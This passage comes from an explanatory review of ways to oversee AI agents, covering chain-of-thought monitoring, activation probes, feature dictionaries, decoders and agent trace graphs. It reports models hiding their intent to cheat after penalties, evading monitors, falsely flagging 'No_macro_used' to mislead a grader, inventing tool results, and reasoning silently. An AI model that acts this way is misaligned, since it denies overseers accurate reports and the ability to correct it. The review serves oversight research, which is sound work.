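The model needed the text to reach its answer, so it can't just have been justifying a decision it had already made. But it might have reasoned in writing about the laboratory values and then factored in the patient's sex at the end without writing it down. To check, the researchers took chains of thought that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and supplied it only at the point where the model settled on an answer. This had about 7% of the usual effect, and the same test with the thyroxine field gave 14%. Most of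 the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, which the fact had shaped without being given as a reason.

The tasks were harmless, and the largest model the researchers tested had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems are thought to have. Their method also assumes that a good explanation should mention any fact that has a sizeable effect on the answers. They expect text to become monitorable again at level 3, where the misconduct itself takes many consecutive steps. This would fit Emmons and colleagues' better results.

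If they are right, the chain of thought is more useful for detecting elaborate schemes than for detecting bias. A company that suspects its agent of deleting complainers would learn more by comparing the agent's decisions with and without the complaints in the files than by reading its reasoning.

### What people understand when they read it

The monitors in these experiments were language models, but Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. The researchers used chains of thought that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for school arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, it had depended on the deleted one.

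Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about a language model's written reasoning. Each question marked one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences it depended on. Participants also saw what the model would have written without the correct earlier sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A technical background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no reliable difference.

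Participants often agreed on the wrong answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for text by DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for text by Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing.

In one of the questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that matters most to it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts its next one with "So first, maybe I should find" and takes a different route. People can go wrong here by choosing an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The model does not need the restatement because it can still read the number in the problem itself.

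An overseer mainly wants to know whether the agent is about to do something wrong, and seldom needs to know which sentence prompted which. The study didn't test whether people notice a line like "Let's hack" or a stated 12-month rule. Its participants also didn't have to accept or refuse a proposal, so it doesn't measure how often people correctly reject one, with or without the reasoning. But an overseer who reads that the agent looked at the payment records and then chose to delete an account may assume that the records affected the choice. The experiment suggests that people are bad at judging such connections, so her assumption could easily be wrong, and agreement among several reviewers would be little reassurance.

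### Whether the words mean what they seem to mean

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues object to calling this text reasoning. In *Stop anthropomorphizing intermediate tokens as reasoning/thinking traces!* (2025), they argue that the text may help a model reach right answers even if it does not mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. Training that rewards only the final answer does not ensure that the intermediate steps are valid. A phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" resembles a person's change of mind but does not show that anything similar happened in the model. They consider readable text dangerous in itself because it gives people confidence in answers they have not checked.

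Experiments by members of the same group support this. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. The models often reached a correct solution through invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on steps from unrelated mazes. These steps still improved the answers, and the models performed about as well as the first ones, sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

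There are two main replies. First, the maze models had learned only from formal search steps, whereas a large language model starts by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it a strong tendency to use words in their usual sense. Second, a monitor doesn't need a complete or valid account of the model's reasoning. If models that are about to cheat usually write about cheating, the text is useful evidence, whatever role the words play in the model's computation. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete and recommend monitoring them as one safety measure among several.

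The second reply is convincing for detecting misconduct, but less so for an overseer who wants to use the text as an explanation. For that use, the evidence from the diagnoses and the arithmetic problems supports Kambhampati's view. Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning text rather than take it at face value. The first reply may also weaken with time. Korbak and colleagues warn that models may drift away from readable English as developers do more training that rewards only results.

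### How much models can do without writing

In *Loss of Oversight*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities to study how oversight might deteriorate. They judged the chain of thought to be the most informative signal that monitors currently have, and they identified more than twenty ways in which oversight in general could get worse. They found that monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, but works best when harmful actions are obviously harmful. They considered methods that read a model's internal states promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

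The Institute had measurements by December, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated.

One study bears directly on whether models need to write out their reasoning. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. They rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Models they had tested earlier could solve problems rated at up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

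As this figure rises, fewer tasks force a model to put its reasoning into words. Some tasks that needed a chain of thought a year ago no longer do, and monitors of those tasks now depend on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may still need few successive steps, because the student may spend most of that time looking for an idea that a model recognises at once. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Astra can plan silently for 40 minutes. It is also unclear whether skill at solving mathematics problems without written working carries over to hidden planning in an office or on a computer network.

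The Institute also found that recent models can control what they write better than earlier ones and evade monitors more often in simulated tests. Its results on control come from tests that explicitly instructed models to leave something out, which they still struggled to do over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. The Institute considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

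### Leaving the reasoning alone

Developers can do several things to keep reasoning readable, and each has a drawback. The most widely discussed is to avoid rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Baker and colleagues tried such a penalty at OpenAI in 2025. With enough training, their model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention to, so a developer who read only the text would have thought the problem was solved.

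The loss is greatest where the actions look normal. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The deletion agent would be such a case, since a query that deletes complainers may look like any other query.

Even if developers never penalise a model's written reasoning directly, they can still influence it indirectly. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. People who rate answers may also see the reasoning and prefer answers whose reasoning sounds nicer. If developers use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks, they may gradually favour models whose cheating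 the monitor misses.

Developers who leave the reasoning text alone give up a possible way to improve the model. Process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results, might teach a model to reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, also cautions that future research may show process supervision is worth using even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues would let developers accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in the model's behavior.

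Developers who avoid training the chain of thought to look safe may also withhold it from the people responsible for an agent's work. If developers showed every chain of thought to customers, they could report problems. But an embarrassing sentence might then cause legal trouble or bad publicity, giving the developer a strong reason to train the text to look safe. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing it to customers.

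### Rewarding clarity

Developers could instead train models to write reasoning that a monitor can use. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a training objective for this. *Loss of Oversight* describes related efforts to make models more forthcoming, including "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct. Many of the experts the Institute interviewed thought such training could become central to oversight as models come to need written reasoning less. Most of these methods are at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether a model that behaves openly in training would do the same in real use.

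The main risk is that the reward improves the text without making it more faithful. A model could learn to write short, orderly explanations that leave out the untidy part of its reasoning, which may be the part an overseer needs. If the reward is instead for mentioning influences, a model could earn it by listing everything in the file. The deletion agent would then mention the complaint every time, whether or not it mattered, and the overseer would learn to skip it. Any such training needs a test in which researchers change the input so that they know which factors had an effect.

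Developers can also get more readable reasoning without rewarding it. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This takes more computation for the same result, so users would pay more and probably wait longer.

### Keeping reasoning in text

Some designs let a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. In a recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, information goes through the same layers several times before the next token appears. A model that can do ten successive steps in one pass through its layers could do forty in four passes, without writing down any intermediate results. In other experimental designs, a model feeds its internal numbers back to itself instead of words. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

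Looping appeals to developers because it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* A developer that rules it out may fall behind competitors that do not.

This question stopped being hypothetical in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed part of Astra's performance to recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the news was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some researchers object to even a small step of this kind because they want a firm norm that no company trades monitorability for performance.

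Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means how much successive work a model can do before it has to write something down. GPT-4, from 2023, could do little of this, so by this argument Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputed The Information's report and said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. Pachocki told reporters that he expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor.

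His figure and the Institute's measurement are compatible, though not equally reassuring. Depth limits the number of successive steps in a pass, and the mathematics test measures how hard a problem the model can solve within that limit. A model that learns to use each step better can improve a great deal on the test with little extra depth. Developers who avoid new architectures would therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning but might not stop it.

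The experts also disagree about whether such designs will become dominant, and outsiders can't settle this while companies keep their architectures secret. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers report this information to the EU's AI Office.

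Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, goes further in its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*. It wants independent evaluators to verify how much step-by-step reasoning a company's models can do without writing it out, including models the company uses only internally. The evaluators could interview employees without having to see the models' designs. Employees would also have a way to tell the evaluators if the company's account was false.

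## Reading a model's internal states

When a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, it still computes that reasoning in numbers, which anyone running the model can record. For each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Later layers build on this list, and the computation for later tokens can use it too. The model turns only the last layer's result into a word, so an activation can hold a decision that affects the text much later or that the text never mentions.

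A company that rents its account-deletion agent from a developer usually can't see these numbers and would depend on the developer to read them.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Before the model had written any of the second line, its activations at the line break contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit", which suggests it was considering rhymes in advance rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme at the end.

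When the researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they suppressed the patterns for both words and added one for "green", the change affected the rhyme only if they made it at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, they added the pattern for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

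Researchers found that a model had planned its rhyming words in advance in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some cases, or the model may not always plan. *What's the Plan?* used simpler methods and reports similar planning in many other models. A rhyme is a plan for a single line, so these results don't show that a model can hold a long plan in its activations.

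### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in an activation. It has a weight for each number in the activation h, and an offset b:

s = w·h + b

The term w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight in w. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score s is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. A standard function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), converts this score to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probe raises an alert if the result is above a chosen threshold.

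To train a probe, researchers collect texts with and without the property, run the model on them and record its activations. They adjust w and b until the probe gives high scores to texts with the property and low scores to the others. A converted score of 0.69 resembles a 69% probability, but is reliable only for cases similar to the training examples. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

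Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to find cases where a model's activations already held its final answer while it was still writing its reasoning. Stopping the model at that point cut its token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

Someone has to choose in advance which property a probe detects, and the probe can't find information the agent never read, such as the billing records in the deletion case.

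### Probes in use at Google

Probes add little computation because they use activations that the model computes anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with a language model that reads the prompts. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

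A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short malicious request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. An improved probe takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest one.

| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories | Overall weighted error |
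|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The overall figure counts a false alarm on ordinary use ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The improved probe did nearly as well as the language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe but sending the 8% of prompts with its least certain results to the language model gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

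These probes are applied to users' requests. Probing the model's own output would be closer to overseeing an agent, but Kramár and colleagues left that for later work. Probes can also go out of date. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. The models still contained the information, and a mapping between the old and new activations made the probes work again.

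### Dictionaries of features

A feature dictionary can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. The usual kind, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of patterns and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each a is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Researchers give a feature a label, such as "rabbit", based on the texts in which it is strongest. Lindsey and colleagues used a related type of dictionary with 30 million features and traced how the features affected one another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

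Their method also exposed a false explanation. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5. When they asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. The answer was right and the explanation was easy to follow, but the model had not done the calculation it described.

Tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A dictionary reproduces activations imperfectly, its labels are rough, and it may have no feature for what an overseer cares about. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that future systems may not represent information internally in ways people can interpret.

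### Decoders that answer questions

People need training to read a list of features, but a decoder, a language model that takes activations as input, describes them in ordinary sentences. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations. Their training examples came from conversations in which an instruction told an assistant to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. They trained the decoder to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the conversation's activations, using the instruction as the source of the correct answer.

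Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting the words just before or after an activation. They tested these "oracles" on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models, based on Gemma-2-9B, hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. For a version of Llama-3.3-70B that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, giving the model an opening such as "The secret is" and letting it continue worked better than the oracle, and this method needs no access to activations.

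Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and seldom show uncertainty. An oracle may also recover nearby words from the activation and answer from those, which tells an overseer who already has the text nothing new. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tests in which this shortcut could not help, and the oracles did little or no better than chance on all three. When the researchers asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem.

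*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving oracles with better training conversations and input from several layers. Additional training can also do harm, because a fine-tuned oracle can fail to report particular concepts that are present in the activation (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

### Decoders that describe without a question

To question an oracle, an overseer has to know what to ask, and the question may prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation into a description. The second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

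L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

They measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if R always returns the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Their decoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which might look like deception to someone reading the log. Descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a feature dictionary supported this. References to deception appeared only where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

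In another, less innocent case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. Its written output didn't explain this line, but the descriptions presented it as a way to mislead a grader.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger test, in which an auditor had to find the motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the decoder and less than 3% without it, even with other tools for reading internal states. The decoder also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 16% of runs of a safety test for destructive coding, 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations. The model almost never wrote down such a suspicion in either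 test. Nobody can directly observe whether the model had this suspicion, but when the researchers made eleven tests more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same in each.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. It was better at inferring an essay writer's native language from the descriptions than from the essay itself. They also gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. In those runs, some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the two kinds of decoder and found that monitors picked out the true account of an activation somewhat better from these descriptions than from an oracle's answer.

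The method generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging activations over a stretch of text. This helped them detect an invention that spanned many tokens, but it obscured a secret word that was clearest at a single token.

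### Descriptions that read well but are false

A decoder's description reads well whether or not it is true. The decoder is trained to produce text from which R can rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such text can identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. Similarly, a shelf number is enough to find a library book but is not a reliable guide to its argument.

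Dingeto tested a published decoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, with false alternatives and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, although the full descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher. Still, a good reconstruction score mostly showed that the description had the right general topic.

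In artificial tasks where Dingeto knew every fact, the two parts of the decoder also developed private codes, in which V used false wording that R had learned to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in their Claude decoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstructions. However, the descriptions contained many false statements about the text the model had read, including quotations that were not in it. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

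A reader can check a quotation against the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's intentions. Bazzani and Mossing briefly rewarded their decoder for true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made its checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. With longer training, some of their audit scores also fell, while the reconstruction kept improving.

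*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs the text behind an activation and passes it to a separate model that answers questions. Readers can inspect this intermediate text. The method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best alternative, and details up to 9.3 points more often. Recovering a model's input accurately is still weak evidence about its plans.

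An independent probe can check some of a model's claims by reading its activations. Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, so that chosen facts stayed easy to read from its activations. A probe then scored true claims higher than false ones in 96% of comparisons, up from 82% without that training. The method works only for facts the developer selected beforehand.

### Checking a description by changing the activation

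If a description is right about a plan, changing that plan inside the model should change its behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the carrot couplet on Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version and took the difference:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

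They then added this difference to the model's real activation, with α setting the strength of the change:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but it switched to the intended rhyme only about half the time. Some of the new lines made little sense.

A second experiment was more convincing because the edit did not contain the words the researchers hoped to see. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included the fact that a scoring program rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change had less effect.

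If editing a description changes the model's behaviour as intended, this shows that the edited part has some connection to the behaviour, but the other sentences may still be false. The original description may not even be necessary, since generic text written by hand might work as well. *VERS* (2026), which edits descriptions to stop reasoning models from checking their work needlessly, did not test this possibility.

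*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which a reading had to help predict how a change to the prompt would affect the model. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with inputs named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

An AI agent read transcripts of many such cases and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a feature dictionary did not improve its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included an explicit causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

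This contrasts with the successes in finding secret words and hidden motives. Researchers had deliberately trained those into the models, which may have made them easier to find than the causes of everyday behaviour.

### What overseers do with these readings

No published experiment seems to test whether probe scores, features or decoded descriptions help working overseers accept good proposals and refuse bad ones. The auditors and predictors in the decoder studies were AI agents. *PatchLens* (2026) tested people, giving 32 members of the public one tool for exploring a language model's workings and 29 another. More of the PatchLens users became confident that they could understand such workings, and 21 of them wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one person in the other group. The study measured confidence and use, but not whether people would catch an agent's mistake.

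The closest evidence from professional use is a set of case reports by Anthropic's researchers. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the decoder's descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They treated the descriptions as leads and had the time, skills and access to the training data to follow them up, whereas a manager who had to approve a deletion request quickly would have only the description.

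## Reviewing the record of what an agent did

A company that can't see an agent's activations can still keep its trace. Reviewers use traces to check finished work, find the cause of a failure and reconstruct incidents. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trace. Ordinary software often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on after a bad decision and produce a wrong result many steps later. The trace of a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure a reviewer is looking for.

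### What a trace has to contain

Huo and colleagues list four things for each step: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it carried out and what it observed afterwards. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and add the agent's permissions, the state of the wider workflow, and details such as times and costs. METR, which evaluates AI models, also expects an incident investigation to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, according to The Decoder. Together these suggest a minimum for the account-deletion agent:

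| Part of the trace | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|
| Instructions, including any that arrived during the run | Whether anyone told the agent what "inactive" meant |
| Reasoning text, and every version of the plan | When it adopted the 12-month rule, and whether it later dropped a step |
| Tool calls with their exact inputs | The date in the database query |
| What each tool returned | How many accounts matched, and how many the database deleted |
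| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Whether the agent that made the mistake is still in use |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether it was allowed to delete current subscribers, and who agreed to it |
| Time of each action | Whether the invoice export finished before the deletion began |

Wang and colleagues warn that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. For example, the deletion agent could log all 400 deletions without recording which customers had paid for the year, and the deletions might erase that information from the database. A reviewer would then need a copy of the account records from before the run.

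Which software writes the record also matters. Besides the harness, a database or network gateway can log the requests it receives. If the agent reports 400 deletions and the database's log shows 4,000, the overseer knows to believe the log. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users questioned the reliability of summaries the agents wrote and preferred a record of observable actions.

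### A log and a graph of the same run

Most systems store a trace in the order in which things happened. Suppose that this time the deletion agent does look up subscriptions:

1. It queries the login records and saves 400 accounts in a file called "inactive".
2. It queries the billing records and saves 90 accounts in a file called "subscribers".
3. It exports the invoices for the accounts in "inactive" to a file called "invoices".
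4. It deletes the accounts in "inactive".
5. It loads "invoices" into the finance archive.

An overseer who reads that the agent checked subscriptions before deleting anything may assume that it spared the subscribers. A graph of the same run has an arrow from each result to every action that used it. Arrows lead from "inactive" to the export and the deletion, and from "invoices" to the archive. No arrow leaves "subscribers", so the overseer can see that the agent fetched the list but apparently never used it. She could also learn this by comparing file names in the log, but that is laborious when there are hundreds of steps.

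*AgentTrails*, a prototype from New York University, builds such graphs from ordinary logs. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, start with the identifiers that appear in each tool's response, such as file names, web addresses and storage numbers. Let K(eⱼ) be the identifiers of a result from step j, and R(aᵢ) the identifiers in the input to the action at step i. The program draws an arrow from the result to the action when

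K(eⱼ) ∩ R(aᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i

The program connects a result to a later input only if they share at least one identifier. In the example, it connects the response at step 1 to the input at step 4 because both contain "inactive".

An agent may also copy account numbers into a command without naming the file they came from. To catch such cases, the program looks for shared values and terms and stores them as possible connections. A language model then suggests corrections to the graph, and the program rejects any that refer to a missing item or make a later result feed an earlier action. The system keeps exact matches, possible connections and the model's corrections separate, so a reviewer can tell how strong the evidence for each arrow is.

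A missing arrow is weaker evidence than an arrow because the graph records only the movement of data. A language model can read all the earlier results in its context, and one of them may influence its next action even if no recognisable value from it appears in the command. The "subscribers" file, for instance, might have led the agent to delete the accounts more quickly, and the graph can't rule that out.

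### Comparing several runs

The same request can lead an agent to use different tools or take steps in a different order. To compare runs, Wu and colleagues describe each action by its tool, its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the original sources of its data. They then calculate how similar two actions are:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the similarity of one feature, from 0 to 1, and the weights w add to 1. Suppose one run of the deletion agent exports invoices with a billing tool and another downloads them from a website. The tool names have little in common (0.2), the inputs and outputs are the same (1.0), and the neighbouring steps are nearly the same (0.9). With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, S is 0.06 + 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.73. The program groups similar actions and merges each group into one node. It draws wider arrows for connections that occur in more runs.

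Comparing runs can expose an omission that a single graph can't. In the original deletion case, the agent never looked at billing, so billing would be missing from its graph, but the graph would look normal. If nine earlier runs had used a subscription list to decide which accounts to delete, the tenth would stand out. AgentTrails also has a simpler table of how often each run called each tool, where the missing billing query would appear as a zero. If every run made the same omission, neither display would reveal it.

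Wu and colleagues demonstrated the system on a physics calculation and on analyses of genetic data, where the lower-scoring runs contained detours from the main path. They have marked 234 correct connections by hand across ten traces but have not published a full measurement of how many the program recovers. They have also not tested the system with users or on very long traces.

### Tests of graph displays

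Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a graph of actions and marks the failed ones in red. Twenty participants used either VibeTrace or the agent's ordinary log to answer questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They were right 95% of the time with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds on average instead of 100.

Another kind of graph shows the options an agent turned down. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tree of the directions a research agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the agent's stated reasons. On the deletion task, such a tree could show that the agent had considered archiving the accounts and decided against it. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with the tree and one with a chat log and a file viewer. They found the agent's decisions much clearer with the tree (a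 median rating of 6.0, against 3.8) and reported a lower workload.

The chat log contained the same rejected options, but participants often missed them among the agent's other messages. The study measured how people rated their own understanding, so it can't show whether they would have caught more mistakes. Some participants found both displays equally useful for judging whether the findings answered their research question.

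*Graph of Trace* (2026) takes a similar approach to scientific agents. According to the paper, its graphs record everything an agent does, while earlier graphs showed only a language model's reasoning.

### Redirecting an agent during a long run

*AgentGUI*, from ETH Zürich, lets a person follow several long runs and change their course. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, offer four views of each run:

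- an activity feed, which separates reasoning, tool requests and tool responses
- a timeline of how long the agent spent on each part of the work
- a console with the commands it ran
- a technical log of its calls to the language model

In the deletion case, the feed would show the 12-month rule if the agent had written it down, and the console would show the date in the query. The timeline might show that the agent spent two seconds choosing the accounts and 20 minutes exporting invoices. The overseer could open the list of accounts in a separate file view while the export was still running, which would give her time to act.

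She can interrupt the agent with a message, such as an instruction to leave out anyone with a current subscription. She can also edit the task description, which the agent reviews after its current turn, or hand the task to a more capable model. VibeTrace lets users go back to an earlier action and continue from there on a new branch, so they keep the sound work. None of these steps restores accounts the agent has already deleted.

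Eight people used both AgentGUI and the standard viewer for the same agents, answering 14 or 15 questions about a finished run in each. They took 90 seconds per question with 93% accuracy in AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% in the standard viewer. One score of 50% with the standard viewer accounts for part of the accuracy gap. The questions came with guidance on where to look, so the study mainly measured how quickly people could find information.

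Zhao and colleagues tested an automated manager, a language model that checks the agent's work and sends the agent back to finish it. A single check raised one small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, but the score measured only whether the required files existed. They have not tested whether people can steer a live run well.

### Three studies of people checking finished work

Finding a fact in a trace is easier than judging whether the agent's answer is right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied the harder task at Microsoft Research, using the Magentic-UI agent. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew how such agents work.

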